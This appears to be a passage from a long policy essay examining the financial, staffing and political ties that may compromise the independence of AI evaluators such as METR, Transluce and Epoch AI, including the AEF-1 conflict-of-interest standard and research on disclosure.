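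Epoch AI lists $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in alongside METR to analyse the Hugging Face attack, received $36 million in November 2025. Coefficient forbids its team members to trade shares on a restricted list or to trade on important private information. Those rules cover the people who choose the grants, but the Anthropic stake came from the couple whose money they give away.

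Tallinn invested early in Anthropic and DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014. "I want to displace money that doesn't care," he said in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023). He has since described his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He argues that well-known founders can always raise money elsewhere, that he can give more when he is richer, and that his giving is needed most if AI advances quickly. He concedes that critics of the policy have a fair point. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic, partly because he feared becoming biased in its favour.

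The size of Tallinn's stake in Anthropic is uncertain. In a 2026 interview on the podcast Manifold, the host said that an AI model had estimated it at about $10 billion, and Tallinn neither confirmed nor corrected the figure. Tallinn said that he had no direct part in Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model, and that individual shareholders have less influence as the company grows. He also praised the decision, which may well deserve it, but he benefits financially when people think well of Anthropic.

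Tallinn gives much of his money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes a round in which he was the only funder. Twelve recommenders estimated how much good each additional dollar would do for each applicant. Tallinn decided how far to defer to each recommender and could adjust the final amounts. The recommenders included Zvi Mowshowitz and Irene Solaiman, who have both commented on embedded evaluators. Such a process makes it harder for a donor to quietly favour an applicant, but Tallinn still controls the final amounts.

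The round recommended about $34 million in total, including these grants:

| Organisation | Recommended in 2025 | Part that depends on other donors giving |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | $2,035,000 | $500,000 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $1,607,000 | $1,392,000 |
| GovAI | $756,000 | $696,000 |
| Metaculus (a forecasting website) | $750,000 | None |
| METR | $548,000 | $428,000 |
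| SaferAI | $311,000 | $111,000 |

The AI Futures Project received the largest grant on the published list, so a good deal of its income comes from an investor in one of OpenAI's main rivals. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the project, is a prominent critic of OpenAI.

Macroscopic Ventures, a nonprofit that made about $30 million in grants in 2025, invested in Anthropic's first two funding rounds, according to the EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* page.

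### Bak-Coleman's argument

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that these connections undermine the case for embedded evaluators. Bak-Coleman starts with the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, which asked companies to rely on evaluators that are "meaningfully independent". AI companies already have staff who check their models, so the case for adding outsiders depends on the outsiders being independent.

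Bak-Coleman then maps the links between AI companies, their investors, charities and the forum's twelve member organisations. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, and the charities set up or support evaluators. People also move between all of these organisations. The map covers METR, Transluce and lesser-known groups. Bak-Coleman says that it is not exhaustive and that a few members, such as the Center for Democracy and Technology, are largely outside the network.

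Bak-Coleman applies a test for independence from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable person outside METR would trust an assessment materially less if they knew all the details. Bak-Coleman uses an analogy from the oil industry, in which a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" has the same investors as BP and Shell and pays a group called "Cleaner Futures" to inspect the two companies. Few people would think the inspectors were independent just because a charity stood between them and the companies.

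The comparison is more persuasive about how the arrangement looks than about how much influence the donors have over the evaluator. Bak-Coleman also mentions the tobacco industry, where Philip Morris funded a foundation meant to work towards a smoke-free world. That money came from the company itself, which could decide whether to keep paying. Tallinn and Moskovitz do not run Anthropic, and both made their first fortunes elsewhere. A closer comparison would be an oil shareholder who also gives to an environmental group. Whether that is a worry depends on how much of the shareholder's wealth is in oil and how much of the group's budget comes from the shareholder.

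Tallinn's financial interest in Anthropic could be large. If his stake is worth $10 billion, a 1 percent fall in the company's value would cost him $100 million, about three times the total of the 2025 grant round. Recipients differ greatly in how much they depend on his money. METR could lose his support without much trouble, while the AI Futures Project would have to replace one of its two main sources of income.

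Bak-Coleman's premise that outsiders are useful only if they are independent is also too strong, because an evaluator with some conflicts can still publish things that a company's employees would not. METR, for example, told the public about Anthropic's private estimate of its research speedup, which Anthropic's own risk staff had not disclosed.

### Three replies

Bak-Coleman expects defenders to answer that some of the billionaires have put their stakes into charitable vehicles. Moskovitz and Tuna have done this, so they can no longer become personally richer from those shares. But the vehicle is still a shareholder, and its future giving still depends on what Anthropic is worth. Anthropic's valuation roughly quadrupled between February and November 2026, so the stake is probably worth several times the reported $500 million if the vehicle has kept it. This defence does not apply to Tallinn,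 who did not dispute in 2026 that he still had a large stake. Bak-Coleman argues that a donor's good intentions do not solve the problem, because it lies in the structure and in whether the public can trust it. That is right about public trust, but a transfer that removes personal profit should still reduce the actual pressure.

Another reply is that hardly anyone else would pay. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that organisations like Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support", and that government institutes had struggled to keep their staff. Berger has an interest in saying so, but these donors did begin to fund AI safety years before most governments or foundations took it seriously. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Coefficient has acknowledged holding "a concentrated share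 of AI safety philanthropic funding" and has asked others to join in and correct its blind spots. (Coefficient is also Transformer's main funder.) The reply explains how the dependence arose but does not make it harmless, and by 2026 it no longer applied to the best-known evaluator, which had plenty of other donors.

Defenders can also say that nobody has shown a donor changing a result. Bak-Coleman names no finding that a donor altered, and no such case seems to have become public. Tallinn's record is some evidence against such influence. He funds the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, and AI Lab Watch, which scrutinises the companies' safety practices. The Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, called in 2023 for a six-month pause in AI development. If governments had listened to any of these groups, his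 shares would probably have lost value.

But donors can affect what the public reads without changing any result, because they help to decide which organisations exist. Holly Elmore, who directs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund it "because they serve Anthropic's interests", according to Transformer. The accusation is not evidence of that motive, since a funder can turn down a campaign group for many reasons. It would be hard to prove or disprove, though, because an organisation that never got started leaves no reports to examine. The lack of a known case is therefore decent evidence that donors don't crudely interfere with results, but very little evidence about how their interests affect which organisations get funded.

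### How METR spreads the risk

METR is the clearest example of an evaluator that has tried to avoid depending on any one donor. Its first large grant, in 2024, was about $17 million of the roughly $38 million that the Audacious Project raised for METR's joint project with the research organisation RAND (METR, *New Support Through The Audacious Project*, 2024). In August 2026, METR announced commitments of roughly $71 million, about four times the size of that grant. The money will pay for work that includes tracking how far AI is speeding up its own development, testing companies' monitoring systems and investigating incidents.

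METR names more than a dozen supporters, including the Packard Foundation, the Sijbrandij Foundation, several individual technologists and funds that pool many people's gifts. Coefficient Giving is not among those named. Tallinn's 2025 grant, even if METR received all of it, would equal less than 1 percent of the 2026 commitments. No single investor in Anthropic appears able to force METR to close by withdrawing funding.

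The list gives no amounts, however, so readers cannot tell whether the $71 million came evenly from many donors or mostly from one or two. The donors may also be less varied than the length of the list suggests. Schmidt Sciences is the philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, who invested in Anthropic's first round, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes Tallinn's money. Donors who profit from the same company may all dislike the same report. METR could resolve most of these doubts by publishing the size of each large gift, as Epoch AI does, and asking large donors to disclose their AI holdings.

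The Survival and Flourishing Fund offers matching pledges, under which an organisation gets part of a grant only if other people also give. One stated aim is to make recipients more independent. How much this helps depends on the matching rate. If Tallinn gives 50 cents for each outside dollar, he supplies a third of the resulting money, but if he gives three dollars for each outside dollar, he supplies three quarters.

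Pooled funds can also include money from AI companies. The AI Safety Fund, which supports independent evaluations among other things, combines donations from Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and other philanthropists with money from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. An evaluator paid by such a fund still gets money from the industry it tests, although it does not answer to any single company.

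### The Anthropic founders' pledge

Future donations from Anthropic's founders may be far larger than any of these sums. The seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. In late October 2026, their shares were worth about $99 billion at the latest private price (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). Anthropic sold shares to the public on 18 November at $83 each, and at that price the pledge was worth $112 billion. That is 16 times the total Coefficient has given away and about 1,600 times METR's $71 million.

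Anthropic's stock market filing describes its founders' giving pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not decided when, how much or to whom they will give, according to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show*. The company has put 846.8 million shares, about 5 percent of its stock, into a Public Benefit Fund. It will also match employees' donations at up to three to one, according to Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*. At the full rate, three quarters of a matched gift would be the company's money, so a nonprofit that accepts employees' gifts but refuses corporate ones would have to decide whether to accept the match.

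Much of the money will go to causes unrelated to AI, such as global health. But Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on Anthropic's latest safety policy, has said that the company's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the kinds of nonprofits that might review it. Such reviewers are supposed to be financially independent of the company. As of March 2026, Transformer had found no published rules on gifts from frontier company employees at several AI safety nonprofits, including the Center for AI Safety and FAR AI.

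METR's ban on such gifts would stop it from taking the founders' money directly, but the wording seems to allow that money to arrive through a pooled fund. If a founder gives to the fund and its managers then choose METR, no employee has directed the donation. METR's supporters include Longview Philanthropy's pooled funds and the Astralis Foundation, and Transformer expects both Longview and Astralis to benefit from Anthropic employees' giving. To exclude this indirect money, METR would have to ask its funders where their money came from, and might have to refuse a large share of it.

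TNW, a technology news site, argues that independent scrutiny of frontier AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", meaning that the budget for checking AI companies will rise and fall with their share prices. That would make planning harder, since a crash could leave evaluators without money just as struggling companies began to take more risks. It also gives an evaluator a reason to avoid hurting the share price, but a fairly weak one compared with the risk of losing the donation altogether. For example, a hypothetical evaluator that expected to receive a thousandth of the founders' pledge, or $112 million, would lose $5.6 million if its report took 5 percent off Anthropic's share price. It would lose the full $112 million if the report made the founders choose another recipient.

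The larger danger is therefore that evaluators will try to please future donors, and this can begin before anyone has given anything. A revocable pledge with no named recipients may encourage every nonprofit in the field to stay on good terms with Anthropic. The founders could reduce this influence by giving the shares irrevocably, and soon, to foundations they do not control. Berger says Coefficient, which Smith calls a favourite of Anthropic's executives, is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". That claim will be harder to maintain if Anthropic's founders and staff become Coefficient's largest donors.

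Most of Anthropic's thousands of employees know the same people, follow the same debates and own shares in the same company, though some may give to groups that want to stop it. If a majority of employees prefer to fund evaluators who share their outlook, those evaluators will grow much faster than the rest.

### Brookings and New America

Research institutes in Washington have more experience of donors with a stake in their findings. In September 2014 the New York Times reported that foreign governments had given American think tanks tens of millions of dollars. Qatar had agreed in 2013 to give the Brookings Institution $14.8 million over four years, partly for a centre in Doha. Saleem Ali, a former visiting fellow at the centre, said he had learned in his job interview that he could not criticise the Qatari government in his papers.

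Brookings denied that funders influenced its scholars. It cited its internal rules and work from the Doha centre that had criticised Qatar's education reforms and its support for militants in Syria. Those papers show that any ban on criticism was incomplete, but readers cannot tell from them what scholars chose to leave out. Ali also described a warning given before any research began, which a review of finished papers would miss.

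The report led the House of Representatives to require, from January 2015, that witnesses from outside government disclose money from foreign governments related to their testimony. Brookings kept its affiliation with its Doha centre until 2021.

Google, Eric Schmidt and his family's foundation had given the think tank New America more than $21 million since 1999, and Schmidt had chaired its board until 2016. In June 2017 Barry Lynn, who ran its programme on monopolies, published a statement praising the European Union for fining Google €2.4 billion. According to the New York Times, Schmidt told New America's president, Anne-Marie Slaughter, that he was displeased. The statement disappeared from the website for a few hours, and about two months later Lynn and his team of around ten people had to leave.

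Slaughter, New America's president, said that Lynn had lost his position for failing to work openly and collegially, and that Google had not asked for his removal. Google also denied any part in the decision. Both denials may be true, because Slaughter was already worried about funding and Google would not have needed to make a threat. In an earlier email about a conference that was likely to criticise Google, she had told Lynn to think about how he was "imperiling funding for others".

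Google and the Schmidts had given only about $1.2 million a year on average. New America had many other donors, but this did not protect Lynn, because colleagues in other programmes relied on the donor he had criticised. The same could happen at an AI evaluator with several teams if one donor pays for most of a team's work. General grants like AI Now's offer some protection.

The New America case became public because Lynn was willing to speak and journalists obtained the emails. His group reopened as the independent Open Markets Institute and kept criticising Google, largely using public evidence. Embedded evaluators who left their employer after a similar dispute could not take its access agreements with them, and their confidentiality terms might prevent them from explaining the dispute.

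## Staff ties and conflict-of-interest rules

Evaluators who leave their employer can usually find well-paid work at AI companies, which want people with the same skills. Many evaluators also came from an AI company. An organisation that refuses companies' money and spreads its income over many donors can therefore still send someone to assess a company they used to work for or hope to join.

### Ties between evaluators and companies

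In September 2026 Curi reported that someone had recently left Anthropic to work at METR. Such moves are common. For example, Page Hedley advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, ran the AI programme at the donor organisation Longview Philanthropy and co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute, according to Bak-Coleman. Hedley now heads Guidelight, which works on AI standards.

Staff who once worked at an AI company may still have legal obligations to it. When METR's founder left OpenAI, the exit agreement included a non-disparagement clause of the kind that Kokotajlo refused to sign. OpenAI later said by email that it would release the founder from the clause, but the agreement allowed changes only in a document signed by both sides, so the email's legal effect was unclear. The founder did not recall worrying about a financial penalty and had assumed that the clause permitted factual criticism.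 But the founder wrote that having signed probably still had some effect, because companies would share secrets only with someone known for keeping agreements. Evaluators who rely on that reputation for access can therefore be slower to criticise a company.

Shares give an evaluator a more direct interest in the result. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no shares in the company, and Apollo Research keeps staff with a financial interest off the evaluation concerned. Some people think share ownership is the smaller problem. In an online discussion about whether safety staff should own shares in their employer, an Anthropic employee argued that friends and colleagues distort judgement far more than equity does, and that choosing to live in Berkeley or San Francisco easily has ten times the effect of equity. Another participant replied that people do not notice everything that sways them,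 so someone who never thinks about their shares has poor evidence that the shares do not affect them. Both may be right, in which case banning shares removes the tie that is easiest to measure but not the larger influence of friends and colleagues.

Family ties are rarer but harder to defend. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said Christiano joined after the investigation ended. This answer is reasonable but incomplete, because it leaves out when OpenAI and Christiano began to discuss the board seat.

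METR's staff also meet company employees at Constellation, their shared research centre, and some of them now work inside Anthropic.

AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier companies are well suited to evaluating models. This is a good reason to hire former employees. Someone who has helped to train a large model knows which records to ask for, whereas the New York Fed's examiners often did not know which records to ask banks for. But the argument does not justify ties that bring no expertise, such as owning shares in a company, being married to one of its directors or talking to its recruiters. Such ties are more common in a small field, but an evaluator can often deal with them by giving the work to a colleague.

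Better pay would also help. METR advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs", which should make a company's offer less tempting. But base salary excludes shares, which are a large part of what AI companies pay.

### Epoch AI and Mechanize

Forecasting organisations also lose staff to industry. In April 2025 Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil left Epoch AI to found Mechanize, which builds simulated workplaces for training AI agents and aims eventually to automate all work. Its investors included Nat Friedman, who had paid for the FrontierMath pilot.

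The move upset people who had valued Epoch for helping the world prepare for AI and did not want its expertise to speed up AI development. Some argued that a forecasting organisation should try not to hire people who would later use what they learned there to profit from faster AI progress.

Critics of this idea worried about its effect on forecasts. An organisation that hires only people committed to the view that artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI about as capable as humans across the board) is close will publish forecasts that restate that view. One of Mechanize's founders had said publicly that AGI was 30 to 40 years away, much later than many people in the field expected. A forecasting team with nobody who held that opinion would have had fewer arguments to answer.

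The other side replied that it had never proposed selecting people by their forecasts. Someone can expect AGI to come late, or have no idea when it will come, and still think hurrying is dangerous. On this view, an organisation could hire people with any forecast as long as they agreed on conduct, much as journalists with different politics all refuse bribes from the people they write about.

People's views on acceptable conduct depend on their views on AI. A person who thinks automation will mainly make everyone richer has no reason to promise not to work on it. A norm strong enough to have stopped Mechanize would also keep out people who doubt that faster progress is dangerous. Contracts are not much help either, because much of the industry is in California, where courts generally do not enforce promises not to join or start a competing business.

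For a forecasting organisation, the case for a range of views seems stronger. It makes judgements about questions that nobody can yet settle, and a team that agrees about everything has no one to catch a shared mistake. A narrower rule could address the most serious worry by requiring staff who are planning a business that depends on AI progress to tell their employer as soon as the plan is serious, and to stop working on forecasts and benchmarks that might affect that business. Readers have good reason to care about plans an author had while writing, because those could have influenced the forecast, while a decision made two years later could not.

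### AEF-1 and METR's test

The main attempt at a common rule for evaluators is AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, which the AI Evaluator Forum published on 4 December 2025. According to its *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the Forum. METR contributed to the standard.

Most of AEF-1 is about the conditions evaluators work under. According to the summary in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), evaluators need enough computing power and time for exploratory tests, and must at least be able to put open-ended queries to the model. They also need control over the scope and methods of the evaluation and how they present the results.

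Under its rules on conflicts, the company under test must not control the evaluator organisationally or financially. The evaluator must publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy, and must have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". A checklist covers specific ties, such as team members who also work for the company or a direct competitor.

METR's policy relies on the general test that Bak-Coleman borrowed, whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment less. This can catch ties that no checklist includes, such as a close friendship with the engineer who built the system under review. The details can also count in an evaluator's favour. A reader might be suspicious of a former OpenAI employee, for example, but trust them more after learning that they had resigned in protest.

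The test's weakness is that METR has to imagine how an outsider would react. Its staff belong to a community where these ties are normal, so they may underestimate how much an outsider would object. SE Gyges, an actual outsider, found METR's social ties more troubling than METR did. METR could improve the test by describing actual ties, without names, to people who do not work in AI and asking how much they would object.

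### Bak-Coleman's objections

After Bak-Coleman criticised the Forum's members in November 2026, people involved in the project pointed Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. Bak-Coleman replied on 3 December with an invented example in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026). A brother and sister start an AI company with their father's money. The brother gives his shares to his sister and founds an evaluator funded by their father's charity. While he is evaluating her company, she offers him a job at four times his salary, with as much equity as he gave up. Bak-Coleman says no specific question in AEF-1's checklist would catch any of this.

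Bak-Coleman also objects that the standard is too long, at about 19 pages compared with roughly one for the conflict policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, and that it neglects research on conflicts of interest. The length comparison is unfair because most of AEF-1 covers other subjects. The complaint about neglected research is more serious, because medical journals closed some of the same gaps long ago.

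The most obvious gap concerns time. The checklist asks only whether staff work for the company "simultaneously", so it misses a job that ended last month and one that may begin next month. Bak-Coleman gives three cases:

- One member of the team that assessed Anthropic's research speed for METR was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment.
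- Luke Hewitt advised OpenAI on the risk that AI could persuade people too well, and OpenAI lists Hewitt as a contributor to its safety report on GPT-4o. Hewitt later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o's behaviour in conversations about mental health.
- Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on METR's Frontier Risk Report, which assessed OpenAI among others. The report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention the earlier job.

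The objection is right about the checklist, but AEF-1 still requires disclosure of job talks, because its broad duty to disclose relevant conflicts plainly covers them. METR seems to have followed that duty in the Anthropic case, since Bak-Coleman's source for the talks is METR's own list of disclosures. Cunningham's case is better evidence of a fault in the standard, because a reader who relied on the checklist would not have learned of the move. The Hewitt case involves a different problem, which is that evaluators who helped to assess a model earlier may be reluctant to find what they missed, whether or not anyone still pays them.

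Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, found that analysts at credit rating agencies gave inflated ratings to their future employers. Kempf (2020), in *The Job Rating Game*, found that analysts who later moved to investment banks were generally more accurate than their colleagues, but not on securities that their future employers had underwritten. The hope of an industry job may therefore encourage good work on most companies but spoil it on the prospective employer. This supports a rule about the particular company with which an evaluator is discussing a job, but not distrust of everyone who might someday leave for industry.

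Another gap in AEF-1 is that it forbids the company under test to control the evaluator but does not expressly forbid a rival to do so. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and if it still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not rule out the assessment. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, as Bak-Coleman acknowledges. A rival's stake could make an assessor too harsh rather than too lenient, and OpenAI might also worry that its secrets would reach the rival. The AI Evaluator Forum's September letter is stricter because it bans ownership by any frontier AI company. That would exclude a rival's subsidiary, but not an assessor in which a rival holds a small stake.

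AEF-1's questions about family are also narrow. They cover shares held directly by a spouse, an equivalent partner or a dependant, so they would miss the sister's shares in the invented example. A question about a spouse's shares would also not by itself reveal a spouse's seat on a nonprofit board, the tie that Curi reports. METR's general test works better for such ties than a list does. Friendship is difficult to regulate precisely, however, and asking evaluators to name every friend at an AI company would produce long lists that nobody could use.

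Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 does nothing about evaluators' wish to be invited back, and that it lets their donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The first objection is correct, but no rule about individual conflicts could do much about the wish, because everyone at the organisation shares it. Adan and colleagues found a similar problem in twelve African projects that evaluated AI. Teams that designed their own tests but relied on others for computing power, data or access never had more than partial independence. This follows partly from the study's definition, which counted evaluators as independent only if they could keep working without a supplier's approval, and so would also exclude embedded evaluators.

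The cases show that someone can answer every question on the AEF-1 checklist truthfully and still leave out facts that most readers would want. The Forum could correct much of this by asking about the previous few years, current job discussions, and relatives who work for the company or sit on its board. The cases do not establish Bak-Coleman's stronger conclusion that AEF-1 gives "clearly captured evaluations" a show of independence. None of them identifies a finding that a tie changed, and in at least one the evaluator appears to have disclosed the tie.

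Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, as updated in November 2026, bars people from evaluating an AI developer's systems if they work for that developer or have a significant financial interest in it, directly or through a spouse or dependant. It has no specific rule for people who recently left a developer, but it requires staff to report potential conflicts and allows extra scrutiny of their work.

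Transluce's policy is unusually open about its funding. In 2025 Transluce received 32 percent of its revenue from Anthropic employees and 6 percent from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted personal donations. METR would have refused all of these donations. Transluce counts donors as employees only if they worked for a developer when they gave, so the 32 percent would exclude a donation from someone who had left Anthropic a week earlier and still held a large amount of its shares.

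### Rules for medical journals and guideline panels

Medical journals mostly rely on disclosure, but they ask about past interests. The journal editors' committee's standard form covers the previous three years, with no time limit for support of the work itself. *PNAS*, a general science journal, counts interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper. Cunningham and the METR team's job-seeker would both have had interests to declare under such a rule.

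Panels that write treatment guidelines have stricter rules, because doctors act on their recommendations. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology treat a panel member's tie to a company as relevant if the company makes a product that competes with one in the guideline. This closes the gap that Bak-Coleman found in AEF-1. A member with a relevant tie may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations it affects. The US Institute of Medicine recommended in 2011 that people with conflicts make up only a minority of a panel and not chair it.

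Letting people with a conflict of interest advise but not vote suits a field with few experts, because the panel keeps their knowledge without giving them a say in the final decision. At an evaluator such as METR, a former OpenAI engineer could explain OpenAI's training records to the team and leave others to decide whether the risk was low. A confident expert can still persuade colleagues without voting, so the arrangement would work best if those colleagues had enough access to check what the expert told them.

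### What disclosure does to advice

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that evaluators could be required to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts, as audit firms do, because disclosure makes bias more visible and easier to manage. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested whether disclosure has that effect in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*.

In one experiment, students guessed how much money was in jars of coins and earned more for accurate guesses. They saw each jar only briefly and from a distance, but got advice from other students who could examine the jars closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others earned more if it was high. In half of the cases where advisers earned more for high guesses, the guessers learned how their advisers were paid.

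| How the adviser earned money | Average advice |
|---|---|
| From accurate guesses | about $16.50 |
| From high guesses, without disclosure | about $20 |
| From high guesses, with disclosure | about $24 |

Disclosure made the advice about $4 worse. Guessers who were told about the conflict discounted the advice, but not by enough, and they earned less than guessers who weren't told. Cain and his colleagues suggest that advisers may have felt freer to exaggerate once guessers had fair warning, or may have exaggerated more to make up for the discount they expected.

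Later experiments found conditions in which disclosure works better or worse. *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions* (Church and Kuang, 2009) found that disclosure reduced bias when the people receiving the advice could punish a dishonest adviser. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found that people trusted advice less after a disclosure but felt more pressure to follow it, because refusing would imply that the adviser was corrupt. This pressure fell when they could decide in private. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) found that advisers who could choose whether to have a conflict were more likely to avoid it, and gave better advice, when they would have to disclose it.

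Evaluators publish under their own names and want their future reports to be believed, unlike the students who advised strangers about coins in the 2005 study. Readers of a public report also decide in private, so the social pressure in the 2013 study is mostly absent. The 2005 result is most worrying for heavily redacted reports, because their readers, like the guessers in that study, cannot examine the evidence closely. Even if they know about every tie, they may not know how far to discount a conclusion. A disclosed tie does less harm when the evaluator publishes enough evidence for others to check, because readers do not have to guess how much difference the tie made.

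The 2014 result suggests a better reason to require disclosure. An evaluator who knows that talks about a job will appear in the report may put them off until the assessment is finished. Disclosure can have this effect only on ties that people can avoid, and only if they know the rule before they start.

### When to disclose and when to step aside

Disclosure is enough when a tie is weak or has ended and gives the evaluator useful knowledge. An evaluator should step aside when they, or someone close to them, could gain or lose from the finding and a colleague could do the work instead. For the ties above, this means roughly the following rules.

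| Tie | Rule |
|---|---|
| Shares in the company or a direct rival, held by the evaluator, a spouse or a dependant | Sell them or stay off the assessment |
| Job talks with the company | Stay off from the first serious conversation until they end |
| A close relative who works for the company or sits on its board | Stay off |
| Past work on the model or safety measures under review | Explain them to the team, but leave the judgement to others |
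| Another job at the company in the past few years | Disclose, and lose the vote if the job ended recently |
| Friends at the company or a shared office | Disclose in general terms |

The rule on job talks is close to one that American accountants already follow. An auditor who is considering a job with a client must report it and leave the audit while the possibility remains open. American law also makes an audit firm give up a client for a time if one of its auditors becomes the client's chief executive or finance chief within a year of working on the audit. An equivalent rule for AI would at present let a company remove a troublesome evaluator by hiring one of its staff. A waiting period before the staff member could join the company would avoid this.

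Stepping aside also leaves fewer people to do the work. Only six people from METR have employee-like access to Anthropic, so losing one removes a sixth of the team. The loss to METR as a whole is smaller, because most of these rules apply to one company at a time. Someone who is talking to Anthropic about a job could usually still work on Google's models. Shares are an exception, because a person who owns shares in Anthropic also gains from a bad report on OpenAI.

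Recusal does not help when everyone in an organisation has the same conflict of interest. METR's staff all have ties to Constellation and an interest in keeping their access to AI companies. METR could move to another building, but it would still want that access. The best remedy for such shared conflicts is a second evaluator with different friends and funders that can see the same evidence and publish any disagreement.

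## Closeness to governments

A government could provide a second evaluator, since it can spend its own money without an AI company's approval. But that evaluator would have to stay on good terms with officials, who may want to hear that AI is safe, or that it is dangerous. Private forecasters who want officials to listen face a milder form of the same problem. People who dislike the policies they recommend may stop trusting their forecasts, but if they recommend nothing, officials may not know what to do with their work.

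### Advocacy and credibility

Epoch AI does not lobby or advocate any position on AI policy, because it wants to inform the public without pushing an agenda. It may still point out what a policy would do. It gives the example of a regulation that applies only to developers who use more than a certain amount of computing power. Epoch might estimate how many developers the regulation would cover, and add that the threshold will have to rise to keep that number small. It would leave lawmakers to decide whether to keep it small.

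Epoch's rule against recommending policies has not stopped it from working with governments. It prefers clients who make important decisions about AI, especially in government, and it has done paid work for the EU's AI Office and two British public bodies. Outsiders cannot tell whether officials acted on what Epoch told them. The rule also does not make Epoch's work perfectly neutral. An estimate of how many companies a regulation would burden is more useful to the regulation's opponents than to its supporters, even if the estimate is correct.

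METR is more willing to give advice. In March 2025 it sent the White House suggested priorities for its AI Action Plan. METR also belongs to a US government consortium on AI safety and to California's Cybersecurity Task Force. It gets a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office on methods for assessing the risk of losing control of AI. The AI Futures Project goes much further and publishes a whole plan for American policy.

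Nobody seems to have measured how advocacy affects the credibility of AI forecasters, but experiments have tested its effect on the credibility of scientists. Kotcher and colleagues (2017) showed 1,235 Americans one of six statements by an invented climate scientist, ranging from a plain report of findings to a call for a particular policy. People trusted the scientist about equally whichever statement they saw, except that they trusted the scientist less after a recommendation to build more nuclear power plants. Zhang (2023) studied a more partisan act, the journal *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden for president in 2020. Donald Trump's supporters who learned of the endorsement trusted *Nature* much less, and fewer of them wanted to read its articles about Covid vaccines. The endorsement had little effect on Biden's supporters.

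These results suggest that a forecaster can recommend a policy without losing everyone's trust, but may lose the trust of people who strongly oppose the policy or see it as the other party's cause. They don't show whether advocacy affects the forecasts themselves. An organisation that has spent years arguing for a slowdown would find it awkward to publish evidence that a slowdown is unnecessary. Under Epoch's rule, staff have one less reason to prefer a particular answer.

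### White House criticism of evaluators

AI safety became more partisan in September 2026, after several leading figures in AI called for slower development. The Trump administration responded by attacking effective altruism, the movement behind much of the funding for AI safety. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reports that the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, described organisations linked to the movement as part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" whose regulations could make the United States less competitive. Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax.

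A few days later, Curi reported that critics had singled out people at METR for their ties to effective altruism as well as to AI companies. The two complaints seem to conflict, since people close to the companies might be too lenient and people who believe in an AI catastrophe too alarmed. They are compatible if, as Sacks has argued about Anthropic, some companies encourage fear of AI to get regulations that hurt their smaller rivals.

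Much evidence supports the complaint about ties to companies, and METR disclosed most of it. The complaint about effective altruism is weaker. METR has repeatedly agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's current models was low, which an organisation set on raising the alarm would not do. Still, people who joined the movement because they feared a catastrophe may be quick to see signs of one, and METR's reply that it takes no money from frontier companies does not address the movement's influence.

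The administration also has an interest, because it wants American companies to develop AI quickly. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that some critics called the administration's attack on effective altruism a distraction from growing public concern about AI. The alternatives to the present evaluators are not clearly more independent. Booz Allen, which already tests AI systems for clients, has few ties to effective altruism but earns most of its revenue from the US government. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese AI companies could review one another's models, but they would have good reason to exaggerate faults as well as to look for them.

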